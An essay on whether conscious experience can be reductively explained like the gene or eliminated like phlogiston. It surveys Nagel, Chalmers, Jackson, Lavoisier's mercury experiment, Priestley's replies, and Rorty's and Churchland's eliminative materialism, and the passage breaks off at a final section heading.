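# Reductionism about consciousness and the phlogiston analogy

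## What reductionists claim, and the extra argument they are asked for

Reductionism about consciousness is the view that physical processes wholly explain conscious experience. Its defenders point out that scientists have explained burning, heat and heredity in terms of ordinary matter and what it does. Critics accept this but doubt that the same approach will work for experience. They hold that explaining experience would require a philosophical argument, which biologists did not need to explain heredity. Some physicalists answer that experience, or at least a certain conception of it, may be like phlogiston, the fire substance that chemists once believed in and later rejected. Judging this comparison requires clarifying what the two sides mean by a few terms, then looking at what happened in the older cases.

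Philosophers in this dispute use "consciousness" to mean the felt side of mental life, which they also call phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. Nagel's *What Is It Like to be a Bat?* (1974) made famous the usual explanation, that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most people assume there is something it is like to taste a lemon but nothing it is like to be a lemon. Doctors use the word differently, calling a patient conscious when she is awake, and psychologists may call a perception conscious when a person can report it.

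Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. A court of appeal, for example, is not identical to any physical object, but it fits the second part of the definition if nothing about courts could differ without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. Physicalists think minds depend on the physical world in the same way. Nearly all physicalists accept at least this much, but some philosophers think the definition is too weak, because a dualist could say that mental facts are a separate kind of fact that physical facts inevitably bring with them.

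Scientists investigating a supposed thing may conclude that it does not exist, as astronomers did with Vulcan, a planet once thought to orbit closer to the sun than Mercury. This is elimination, which also happened to phlogiston. They may find that two names or descriptions refer to one thing, as "the evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to Venus. This is identification. Or they may explain the thing wholly in terms of more basic processes, which is reductive explanation. Identification and reductive explanation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can learn that the evening star is the morning star without learning how anything works. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), gives digestion as an example of reductive explanation without identification. Very different bodies might digest in very different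 ways, but a physiologist could still explain any one animal's digestion by its underlying processes.

In *The Futility of Reduction*, McGinn argues for dropping the word "reduction" because it suggests that the thing reduced is somehow less real. He argues that science has produced identifications and eliminations, and nothing "hovering between" them. He seems right that a thing either exists or does not, but most reductive views never denied this. They explain how a thing works without eliminating it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Reduction*, they are normally realist about what they reduce.

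### The gene

The gene is a good first case because biologists described what genes do before they knew what genes were. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word in 1909 and wanted it to be free of any theory about what genes are made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gene*, he meant it to express only the idea that "something" in the gametes (the egg and sperm cells) helps to determine a property of the developing organism. In the 1920s, Hermann Muller held that a gene must reproduce itself faithfully, including any mutations, and must also help the cell make other materials. George Beadle and Edward Tatum later gave a more specific account of the second task through experiments on bread mould, in which they looked for mutants that had lost a step in a known nutritional pathway. The results supported the idea that each gene is involved in making one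 particular enzyme.

Researchers still did not know what carried out these tasks. Experiments on bacteria and viruses, some using radioactive labels to track one kind of molecule separately from another, then gave evidence that it was DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure with the help of X-ray data, and the structure makes it fairly clear how DNA does both tasks. Its two strands fit together in fixed pairs of chemical units, so each strand, once separated, serves as a template for a new partner. If one unit changes, the cell copies the change. The order of the units along a strand determines the order of the building blocks in proteins, including enzymes.

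After this, no question of the kind that troubles philosophers of mind remains. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers imagines someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene. This person has misunderstood the word, because to be a gene is just to store and transmit hereditary information. This is a functional analysis, which defines a thing by its causes and effects, and it lets the biologist stop once she has found the mechanism.

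The real history is messier than the example. The gene concept has kept changing, researchers in different fields mean somewhat different things by it, and early geneticists already knew that most genes affect many traits and that many genes affect each trait. So DNA did not simply satisfy a precise definition agreed in 1909. But the changes were all to biologists' account of which functions genes have and which stretches of material have them. None of these biologists thought that a gene might also have some further feature that an account of its functions would miss.

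### Nagel's demand for an analysis

Nagel complained that "every reductionist has his favorite analogy from modern science," such as water and H2O, lightning and electrical discharge, or the gene and DNA. He thought it very unlikely that any of these would shed light on the mind. He argued that a reduction must rest on an analysis of the thing to be reduced, and that if the analysis leaves something out, the reduction addresses the wrong problem. The analyses of mind of the time defined mental states by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what behaviour they produce. Nagel accepted that experiences have such roles but denied that there is nothing more to them, since one could ascribe the same functional states to a robot that behaved like a person and felt nothing. He conceded in a note that such a robot might be impossible, but argued that nobody could discover this merely by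 analysing the concept of experience.

He also thought the scientific analogies fail because reduction in general moves away from any particular creature's point of view, and with experience that point of view is what we are trying to explain. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event, and physicists get closer to what lightning is by setting aside how it looks to human beings. But if we set aside the bat's viewpoint, it is hard to see what remains of what it is like to be a bat.

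Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, was not persuaded by Nagel's bat example, although he opposed physicalism himself at the time. He argued that if humans cannot extrapolate from familiar experiences to a bat's, that may only be a limit on human imagination, and physicalism does not imply that humans can imagine every experience. Nagel had said in a note that his point was about what it takes even to form a conception of the bat's experience, which is a somewhat different point. Whoever is right, the demand for an analysis applies just as much to a person's own toothache.

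### The argument in steps

Chalmers turned the demand into a distinction between two kinds of problem. The easy problems are to explain how the brain performs functions such as discriminating stimuli, integrating information, directing attention and producing reports, where a function is any causal role in producing behaviour. He allowed that solving them might take a century or two. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with experience at all. Someone who says "you have explained how the brain reports its states, but you have not explained reportability" makes the same mistake as the person who wants more about the gene. But it does not seem to be a mistake to say that the functions have been explained and experience has not. The philosopher Joseph Levine had already used the term "explanatory gap" for this apparent failure of physical facts to show why a state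 feels as it does.

From here critics can argue that reductionists about consciousness owe something that reductionists about heredity did not:

1. A reductive explanation shows how more basic processes do what the thing to be explained does. It is complete only if doing those things is all there is to the thing, in other words only if the thing has a functional analysis.
2. For genes, everyone grants the functional analysis.
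3. For experience, philosophers dispute it.
4. Experiments show which mechanisms perform which functions, and which of them go together with experience. They do not show that the functions are all that needs explaining.
5. So a reductionist about experience owes a philosophical argument, either that experience does have a functional analysis or that physicalism can do without one.

The five steps only place a burden of proof on reductionists, who might meet it. Chalmers himself goes further and argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function, that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness, and hence that no physical account can explain it.

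Scientists tend to resist step 4, and an example helps to explain it. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed around 1990 that certain rhythms in the cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, are the basis of consciousness, partly because the rhythms might bind together information about, say, the colour and shape of one object. If every experiment supported their theory, researchers would know how the brain binds information and that binding goes with experience. Somebody who thinks that there is nothing more to experience than such functions would then consider experience explained. Chalmers would expect the same data but would still ask why binding should feel like anything. In his 1997 reply to critics, *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, he reported that he had never seen an experimental result implying that functions are all that need explaining.

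A reductionist may answer that experiments alone did not settle the older cases either. Peter Carruthers, himself a reductionist, makes a similar point about gases in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*. Even if physicists have shown that the motions of molecules behave exactly as temperature and pressure do, temperature and pressure could in principle be separate properties running in parallel with those motions. Only simplicity and explanatory reach rule that out. The same could be said of a gene that was separate from DNA but always accompanied it. So every reduction assumes something beyond the observations, and the critics' contrast is less sharp than they suggest.

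It does not vanish, though. Nobody has any reason to believe in the shadow gene, because biologists believed in genes only to explain inheritance, and DNA explains inheritance without a shadow gene. In 1909 the gene was a posit, something supposed to exist because it would explain other things, whereas Chalmers considers experience a datum, something any theory has to explain. Simplicity is a good reason to drop a posit that is no longer needed to explain anything, but a much weaker reason to drop a datum. Whether experience is a datum is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

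Step 1 has critics too. Carruthers accepts that, for any physical and functional account, he can imagine a creature that fits it but lacks *these* feelings, as long as he picks the feelings out with a phenomenal concept. This is a concept a person applies to an experience by having or recalling it. He denies that a reductive explanation must describe its target in that way. He thinks it has to explain why experiences seem subjective, private and impossible to put into words, and that nothing in principle prevents this. Step 1 does assume that there is one right description of what needs explaining, and that assumption deserves its own argument, though a critic will say that Carruthers has changed the subject.

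### Two ways to pay

Chalmers sorted the physicalist replies into types, with labels that are still used. Type-A physicalism is the view that once the functions are explained, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Some type-A physicalists say that consciousness does not exist, while others say that it exists but that the word just means certain abilities to access and report information. Chalmers regards this difference as one of terminology. Type-A physicalists hold that experience is like the gene, and that it is a mistake to think a further question remains.

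Type-B physicalists hold that the concepts of experience and of brain process differ but pick out the same physical thing. People have to discover this a posteriori, with the help of observation and not by reflecting on the concepts alone, as they discovered that water is H2O. Type-B physicalists agree that there is a phenomenon to account for beyond the functions themselves, and they hope to account for it by identifying it with something physical.

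Two thought experiments illustrate the difference. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that behaves as she does but has no experience. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism seems to be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* sets out. In his 1982 paper, Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red, so Jackson argued that the physical facts were not all the facts.

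Type-A physicalists reply that zombies make no sense on reflection, and that Mary gains at most a new ability. Type-B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable, in that we can't rule them out a priori (by reasoning from concepts alone), but hold that they are still impossible. On this view, Mary learns a fact she already knew in a new way.

Both kinds of reductionist need a further argument. Chalmers complains that type-A physicalists mostly offer more analogies, which cannot help when the dispute is over whether the analogy holds. He says that even Daniel Dennett, the best-known type-A physicalist, grants that at first sight something more than functions needs explaining. He thinks the more careful type-A arguments point out how awkward the alternatives are. Type-B physicalists have a different difficulty. Mary, in her room, could work out from the physical facts that DNA is the gene,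 since she knows what "gene" means and can see that DNA fits, but she could not work out in the same way that some brain process is the experience of red. So identifying experience with a brain process looks like an assumption added to the theory, whereas identifying the gene with DNA follows from the physical facts. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker reply that even truths about genes and water do not follow a priori from the physical facts. If they are right, the contrast in step 2 weakens as well.

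Jackson later changed his mind and tried to supply the extra argument. *Postscript on Qualia* argues that Mary's coming to know something new has a purely physical explanation, and that people should not hold opinions about their sensations that go beyond the best theory of what causes those opinions. Jackson concludes that Mary learns nothing beyond the physical facts. He suggests that she only seems to learn more because the senses quickly deliver information about how things are related and what they do, which normally takes a lot of work to collect. The argument is serious, but it relies on a maxim about rational opinion and on a premise close to causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Nobody had to defend either of these to show that DNA does the work of genes.

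### The caterpillar in the safe

Nagel doubted reduction, but he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false. He argued that nobody yet understands how it could be true. He compared someone who says that mental events are physical events to a pre-Socratic philosopher who said that matter is energy. The statement would have been true, but neither the philosopher nor his listeners would have had the background to understand why.

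However, someone can have evidence that a claim is true without understanding how it could be. Nagel gives the example of a person who knows nothing about insects, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and finds a butterfly when he opens it weeks later. If he knows the safe stayed shut, he has reason to believe that the butterfly is, or once was, the caterpillar, though he may have no idea in what sense. For all he can tell, the caterpillar contained a tiny winged parasite that ate it and grew. Nagel thought people might similarly have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, partly because mental events have physical causes and effects, without understanding how this can be so.

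That leaves a reductionist some room to believe that consciousness can be reduced before he can explain how, so the older cases are worth examining for what each establishes. For each, we can ask what had to be explained and what scientists had to assume. We can also ask whether they explained the thing, identified it with something else, or gave it up. With the gene, biologists had to explain how parents pass on traits and how something in the cell helps to produce them. They kept the gene and found that DNA plays that role. They assumed that a gene is nothing over and above whatever plays that role, and nobody had a reason to object.

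## Phlogiston: how it explained burning, and why chemists gave it up

Phlogiston theory was a good theory, and it was chemists' leading explanation of fire for most of the eighteenth century. Chemists eventually concluded that phlogiston did not exist, whereas biologists kept the gene.

They thought of phlogiston as a substance present in everything that can burn. Georg Ernst Stahl, a German professor of medicine, developed the theory early in the century from an idea of Johann Becher's. Phlogiston was a "principle", which in the chemistry of the time meant a basic substance that lends its own character to whatever it joins. It made wood combustible and gave metals their metallic properties. On this view a metal is a compound of phlogiston and a calx, the powder that the metal turns into when someone heats it in air. (Chemists now call most calxes oxides.)

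In phlogiston theory, burning is the escape of phlogiston. A log consists of ash and phlogiston, and when it burns, the phlogiston leaves as flame and heat while the ash stays behind. Charcoal leaves hardly any ash, so chemists took it to be nearly pure phlogiston. A metal that rusts or turns to calx also loses phlogiston, only more slowly. Phlogiston chemists were right that a rusting nail and a burning log undergo the same kind of change, which is far from obvious.

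The theory also explained smelting. People had known for thousands of years that heating certain ores with charcoal produces metal. According to Stahl, the charcoal gives its phlogiston to the calx in the ore, and the two combine to form metal. According to Allchin's *Phlogiston After Oxygen*, a chemist could heat a metal to release its phlogiston and then restore the metal with charcoal.

A candle under a jar soon goes out, although most of the air is still there. Phlogiston chemists explained this by saying that air must absorb the phlogiston a flame releases, and that a given amount of air can hold only so much. In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley obtained a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned much more brightly than in ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained little or no phlogiston and so could absorb the most.

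The theory had trouble explaining changes in weight. A thing that loses one of its parts should get lighter, and a log does seem to, but metals get heavier when they turn to calx. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who led the opposition to phlogiston, burned iron in pure "vital air", his name at the time for Priestley's gas. He started with 100 grains of iron (about 5 grams) and ended with 135 or 136 grains of burnt iron. About 70 cubic inches of the gas disappeared, and at roughly half a grain per cubic inch, that gas weighed about as much as the iron had gained.

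This did not refute the theory on its own. A few chemists supposed that phlogiston has negative weight, but most took the more sensible view that the metal absorbs something from the air, as Lavoisier said, and also gives off phlogiston (Chang 2010, *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*).

### Twelve days with a flask of mercury

Lavoisier described his best-known experiment, which used mercury, in his 1789 textbook, the *Elements of Chemistry*. He put four ounces of mercury in a flask whose long bent neck opened under a bell-glass, which stood in a trough of mercury to keep outside air out. The flask and bell-glass together held about 50 cubic inches of air. He kept the mercury in the flask close to boiling for twelve days. Small red particles appeared on its surface on the second day, grew for four or five days, and then stopped growing.

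When the apparatus had cooled, only 42 or 43 cubic inches of air remained, about a sixth less than at the start. This air put out a burning taper and suffocated animals in a few seconds. Lavoisier collected the red particles, which weighed 45 grains, and heated them more strongly in a small retort. They turned into 41½ grains of liquid mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a taper burned with a dazzling light. When he mixed this gas with the 42 cubic inches of spent air, the mixture was just like ordinary air.

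Lavoisier's figures agree well. The red powder weighed 3½ grains more than the mercury that came out of it, and the 7 or 8 cubic inches of gas would weigh about 3½ to 4 grains. The volume of gas also matches what the air had lost. The powder was mercury oxide, and 45 grains of it contains about 3.3 grains of oxygen. Lavoisier admitted that he had merged two or three runs into one account, which may partly explain the close agreement, but the result is right.

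In Lavoisier's explanation, only one substance moves. Part of the air combines with the mercury to form the red calx, and strong heat drives that air out again.

A phlogiston chemist can explain the first half of the experiment by saying that the mercury gave off phlogiston, which spoiled the remaining air, and also took something in. The second half is harder to explain, because the calx turned back into metal in a retort with no charcoal to supply the phlogiston. In an earlier memoir, Lavoisier had checked that the red powder was a proper calx by heating it with charcoal in the ordinary way. At that point he was still willing to call this reduction "with the addition of phlogiston", as a customary expression.

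Priestley answered in 1796, when by his own account he had few allies left. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water*, he argued that this calx of mercury had absorbed air while losing little or none of its phlogiston, so it did not need to regain any. Another calx of mercury, which he prepared from a mineral salt, did not turn back completely into mercury with heat alone. It also needed charcoal, iron filings or inflammable air (the gas now called hydrogen). Since that calx needs phlogiston to become mercury, he reasoned, all mercury must contain phlogiston.

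He was right that one calx of one metal proves little about the rest. But his reply undermines the theory's central idea, that a metal becomes a calx by losing phlogiston, because it implies that mercury can become a calx without losing any. His second calx was also doubtful evidence, since he allowed that it might still contain some acid.

### What went and what stayed

When chemists eventually gave up phlogiston, they kept most of what phlogiston chemists had found out about fire, rust and smelting: burning and rusting are the same kind of process, smelting reverses it, and a flame in a closed jar uses up the air's capacity to support burning. Lavoisier's followers explained burning differently, but they did not doubt that it happens. In the terms used earlier, phlogiston was a posit meant to explain a datum, burning.

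Chemists did lose an explanation when they gave up phlogiston. Stahl's theory explained why metals are so alike by saying that they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier counted metals as simple substances and had no other explanation for their similarity. He also needed another source for the heat and light of a fire, and proposed caloric, a supposed fluid of heat that oxygen gas gives up when it combines with something. Chemists later abandoned caloric too.

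### Could phlogiston explain anything at all?

Many people think phlogiston theory was empty, a criticism that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning, has popularized. He argues that chemists fitted phlogiston to results they had already seen. For example, he says they did not predict that a flame would go out in a closed container, but watched it go out and then said the air must be full of phlogiston. In his view, they could not even use the theory to rule out any result.

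He is probably right about the jar, because nothing in Stahl's basic idea implies that air has a limited capacity for phlogiston. But the charge is wrong about the theory as a whole. By 1783 Priestley had come to think that inflammable air was phlogiston itself. If so, heating a calx in inflammable air should turn it into metal without any charcoal. This was a real prediction that could easily have failed, but when Priestley used a large burning lens to heat minium, a calx of lead, in inflammable air, he got lead.

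The theory also ruled out some results. It implied that a calx cannot become a metal unless something supplies phlogiston, and Lavoisier's red powder was awkward for Priestley only because of this implication. Some versions of the theory failed. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan proposed that calxes contain water or fixed air (carbon dioxide), but experimenters could get fixed air out of a calx only if it contained carbon as an impurity, and Kirwan gave up phlogiston.

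Events after 1783 fit Yudkowsky's description better. Lavoisier reasoned that the calx in the lead experiment must have lost weight as it became lead, and that the lost part was oxygen, which had combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, where a little extra water would go unnoticed. When he repeated it over mercury, water appeared, as expected.

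Henry Cavendish, whose work on burning inflammable air had led Lavoisier to this idea, then tried to save phlogiston by proposing that inflammable air is water with phlogiston added and dephlogisticated air is water with phlogiston removed. When the two burn together, the surplus phlogiston in one makes up for the lack in the other, leaving plain water. The proposal also explained why a calx weighs more than its metal. Iron gives its phlogiston to the surrounding dephlogisticated air, turning it into water, which joins the calx and makes it heavier. Cavendish saw that, on this theory, adding dephlogisticated air to a body was equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water, so experiments could hardly decide between him and Lavoisier.

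The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that phlogiston chemists were from then on only patching up their theory, while Lavoisier's side kept making successful new predictions. One of his examples is the prediction that iron filings left in water would rust and give off hydrogen, which they do. Chang replies that Cavendish could have derived the same result, since iron that gives its phlogiston to water would turn some of the water into inflammable air. Lavoisier also had not predicted that burning hydrogen makes water. He expected an acid, and tried several times to produce one without noticing the water.

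Chang seems to be right that Lavoisier's record was no better in this respect. Still, if Cavendish's phlogiston made no difference to any result, a chemist could drop it for the same reason that nobody believes in a shadow gene accompanying the DNA. Chang replies that counting substances does not clearly favour Lavoisier, who needed caloric and a separate substance of light. That is a fair reply to a simple count, but it gives little reason to keep phlogiston.

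### Did chemists drop it too soon?

Chang also thinks historians have exaggerated how fast and how completely chemists changed their minds. Several German-speaking chemists used oxygen to explain weights while keeping phlogiston for what we would now call energy. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, told the astronomer William Herschel that the French system was already tottering. Humphry Davy, who was about ten when Lavoisier's textbook appeared, later toyed with systems of chemistry that brought phlogiston back.

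In Chang's view, phlogiston did not return because chemists gradually came to think of substances as arrangements of building blocks that keep their weight through every reaction. A principle that passes its character on to other things did not fit this picture well. Lavoisier's own chemistry fitted it only partly, since he thought of oxygen as the principle of acidity, an idea that later chemists also rejected.

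In other work, Chang goes further and argues that chemists should have kept phlogiston and that science would have benefited. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, considers those benefits unlikely. He agrees that keeping phlogiston would have been rational, because several prominent phlogiston chemists had identified it with hydrogen and the identification was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century, but he thinks giving it up was rational too. If phlogiston was hydrogen, which exists, it is odd to say that there was no such thing as phlogiston.

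### What the word referred to

The usual view is that "phlogiston" referred to nothing. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) lists it with "luminiferous ether" (the medium once thought to carry light waves) as a term from a successful theory that seems to refer to nothing real.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to nothing. If Priestley meant whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air, the phrase referred to nothing, because there was no phlogiston to leave. But when he reported how brightly a candle burned in dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas in his vessel, which was oxygen.

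This lets us say, as we surely want to, that Priestley discovered many truths about oxygen. But Priestley would not have recognised two uses. He thought he was talking about one gas, which he had in a vessel and which lacked phlogiston. We can sort his sentences into the two uses only because we know which of his beliefs were false.

Other philosophers have looked for truth in the theory as a whole. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston chemists described part of the world's causal structure correctly, and that some of their central terms can count as referring. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, defend a similar view by setting the two theories' accounts of the same reactions side by side. In simplified form, with Priestley's lead experiment as the last case, the comparison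 looks like this:

| Process | With phlogiston | With oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | metal (calx + phlogiston) → calx + phlogiston, which enters the air | metal + oxygen → calx |
| Dissolving a metal in acid | metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt + phlogiston, as inflammable air | metal + acid → salt + hydrogen |
| Heating a calx in inflammable air | calx + phlogiston → metal | calx + hydrogen → metal + water |

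Stahl's followers thought the calx was simple and the metal a compound, while Lavoisier thought the reverse. But the two sides agreed about which reactions occur and which ones reverse each other. Schurz and Votsis think modern chemistry explains this agreement. A metal that oxidises gives up electrons to its partner, and it takes electrons back when it becomes a metal again. So although "phlogiston" refers to nothing, they hold that "dephlogistication" indirectly referred to giving up electrons and "phlogistication" to accepting them.

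Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, objects that such accounts assume modern chemistry is true, and that modern chemistry then explains the old theory's success better than shared structure does. That may be so, but the two patterns still match, and one can accept this without thinking that science discovers only structure.

Electrons, hydrogen and heat each match part of the description of phlogiston. Electrons do leave the metal atoms when a metal turns to calx, but they go to the oxygen and stay in the calx. Phlogiston was supposed to escape, and nobody could collect electrons in a jar as inflammable air. Hydrogen does fill a jar and does turn lead calx into lead, but pure lead contains no hydrogen. Heat does come off a fire, and James St John, a supporter of the oxygen theory whom Boantza and Gal quote, thought this was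 enough to call it phlogiston. He wrote in 1788 that what vital air releases in burning is still phlogiston, because it is still the matter of heat, whether one calls it phlogiston, caloric or fire. On his usage, Lavoisier had kept phlogiston but moved it from the fuel to the air.

So there were at least three candidates for phlogiston, each fitting some of what chemists had said about it and clashing with the rest. Chemists could have chosen one and corrected their other beliefs, as they did with oxygen. Lavoisier made up the name "oxygen" from Greek words for "acid" and "to produce", because he thought that oxygen makes acids acidic. Davy's work on muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid), which contains no oxygen, put an end to that idea. Chemists concluded that Lavoisier had been wrong about acids, not that oxygen does not exist.

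Chemists had a good reason to keep the word "oxygen" and drop "phlogiston". Oxygen was a single gas that anyone could prepare and test, so the word still referred to something after part of the theory was abandoned. With phlogiston, the flame, the gas in the jar and what a calx lacks turned out to be different things. Even so, the experiments did not force the choice of words. If chemists had continued to identify phlogiston with hydrogen, schoolchildren might now learn that phlogiston is the lightest gas and that early chemists mistakenly thought metals contained it, and every fact about burning would be the same. Eliminating something is therefore partly a decision about how much of what people believed about it can be false before the word stops referring, and anyone who compares a mental state to phlogiston has to make that decision too.

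## Beliefs and sensations compared with phlogiston

In the 1960s a few philosophers proposed that some mental states might turn out not to exist, as phlogiston did. Their view, eliminative materialism, is that the everyday understanding of the mind is badly wrong and that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that eliminative materialists agree with dualists that nobody will ever identify these states, as ordinarily understood, with anything in the brain. Dualists conclude that the states are not physical, while eliminative materialists conclude that they do not exist.

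Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, introduced the position in two 1963 articles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. Like many philosophers then, he thought that the ordinary notions of pain and thought are notions of something non-physical. If so, every physicalist has to deny that there are pains and thoughts in the ordinary sense. Feyerabend could accept this because he held that the theories people accept fix what their observation sentences mean. Two people who both say "I am in pain" may therefore be making incompatible claims. People who grew up with a physical theory of the mind could still say this and mean something about their nervous systems.

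### Rorty's demons

Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, applied a similar idea to sensations, leaving thoughts aside. He began with the objection that if sensations are brain processes, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so some brain processes would be dim or nagging, and after-images would be open to public view. J. J. C. Smart had tried to avoid this by translating reports of sensations into neutral language. "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" became, roughly, "something is going on like what goes on when I really see an orange". Rorty thought physicalists could skip the translation. Physicists say that what people used to call a quantity of caloric fluid is the motion of molecules, and they don't worry that molecules lack some of the features people ascribed to caloric.

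His main example is a tribe that thinks demons cause illness. Its witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see the demons near the patients, a blue one with a long nose beside epileptics and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. They know that the red one dislikes a certain mould, so they give it to pneumonia patients. A visiting doctor would tell them that germs cause pneumonia and mushrooms cause hallucinations, but it is hard to name a prediction of the tribe's that fails. A clever witch-doctor could accept all of the visitor's science and say that the demon and the germ cause the disease together.

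Rorty answers that the witch-doctor must now explain why only witch-doctors can see demons and why germs cannot cause disease by themselves. Anyone who stops believing in demons gets rid of both problems and can predict just as much as before. The same reasoning counts against the shadow gene and Cavendish's late version of phlogiston.

Rorty thought that neuroscientists might one day be in the visiting doctor's position. They could explain whatever people now explain by sensations, and could tell someone who had reported pains for years that he had been reporting the firing of certain nerve fibres. Rorty granted that it sounds absurd to say that nobody has ever felt a pain, but he thought this was because the word "pain" is so convenient. Physicists could in principle describe the world without the word "table", but people go on believing in tables because doing without the word would be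 a great nuisance, while "demon" is easy to give up. He thought people would almost certainly never give up "pain" either, and claimed only that they could.

This makes existence depend too much on which words people find convenient. Doctors have replaced the word "consumption" with "tuberculosis", but they still think that people died of consumption. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish eliminating a thing from eliminating talk about it, and neither implies the other. The physicist Ernst Mach, for instance, denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to go on talking about them because doing so was useful. Rorty may well be right that people could predict and describe everything without mentioning sensations, but that isn't enough to show that there are no sensations.

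Rorty saw a more serious difference between the two cases. When people stop believing in demons, they can still say what the witch-doctors were seeing by calling it a hallucination, which moves it into the mind, the "great dumping-ground of out-dated entities". But sensations are already in the mind, so the physicalist can't move them there. Rorty therefore had to say that people who report pains are reporting brain processes without inference, and always have been. To defend this he assumed that there is no awareness before language, so that a child who learns to say "I'm in pain" is simply learning to respond to a nerve event with some words. He took this assumption from Wittgenstein and his followers and did not argue for it again. Rejecting demons requires no such assumption, and it is a large one, since most people would say that a baby with colic feels something before it can talk.

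It is also questionable whether Rorty eliminated anything. If people who report pains are reporting events in their nerves, then pains seem to exist and to be events in nerves. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that eliminative materialists must say either that the word "pain" refers to nothing, like "demon", or that it refers to something in the brain, which makes their view an ordinary identification. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, replies that Rorty, and W. V. Quine before him, knew this distinction and denied that it matters much. On his reading, the early eliminativists were proposing a method for revising concepts as science advances, and claims about what does not exist came later and depended on the results.

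Tümkaya is probably right about the history, but his reading makes the comparison with discarded substances less striking. A chemist who says that phlogiston was really hydrogen is also revising a concept while still believing in phlogiston.

### Churchland on beliefs and desires

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the view the form most philosophers now discuss, but he applied it to beliefs, desires and similar states rather than to experience. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that it will rain. He mentions felt qualities only at the start, where he says that they had looked like the main obstacle to materialism twenty years earlier and that this obstacle was now dissolving. For support he cites Feyerabend, Rorty and his own earlier book. The paper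 does not argue that experience is like phlogiston.

Churchland first argues that folk psychology, the everyday understanding of beliefs and desires, is a theory. People explain and predict what others do using rough, unwritten laws. One is that a person who fears something wants it not to happen, and another is that a person who hopes for something is pleased to learn that it has happened. Churchland compares these to laws in physics. The law relating force, mass and acceleration uses relations between numbers, and folk psychology uses relations between propositions. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q unless he is confused or distracted. On this view, the belief that another person has a mind is a hypothesis that explains that person's behaviour, and a Martian with a quite different psychology could arrive at it too.

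If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and Churchland argued that its record is poor. It does not explain sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, or how a person catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it is applied to fewer things than before, since people no longer explain the wind by its anger or the sea by its fury. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form one account of human beings, and Churchland saw no sign that beliefs and desires would fit into it. Folk psychology reminded him of alchemy as it stood when modern chemistry was taking shape. He concluded only that a theory with this record is a serious candidate for elimination.

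Some of the objections to folk psychology are unfair. It is mostly about what people want, think and do, so its failure to explain sleep is no more evidence against it than genetics' failure to explain sunburn is evidence against genetics. Its defenders add that psychologists have built fruitful research on it and that it predicts a great deal. For example, if a friend says she will be at the station at noon, the best guess is usually that she will be there.

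Eliminativists reply that phlogiston theory was successful too. Chemists' work on rust and smelting shows that it was, so success in prediction does not prove that beliefs exist. But chemists gave up phlogiston when Lavoisier had a better account of the same reactions, and in 1981 Churchland had no rival theory to offer, only speculative sketches. In one of them, people exchange signals directly between brains by microwave and no longer need sentences. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon proposed a more definite rival, based on neural-network models of memory that store information so diffusely that no separate part of the network corresponds to any one belief. They argued only that if such models are right about human memory, then there are no beliefs of the ordinary kind.

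Many critics have also said that eliminative materialism refutes itself, since anyone who asserts it must believe it. Churchland answers that this assumes the theory in dispute, because the idea that assertions express beliefs is part of folk psychology. He compares the critic to someone in the seventeenth century who argues that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must lack it and so be dead. His answer seems correct, although he still needs to explain what assertion is if it has nothing to do with belief.

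### How to save phlogiston with a definition

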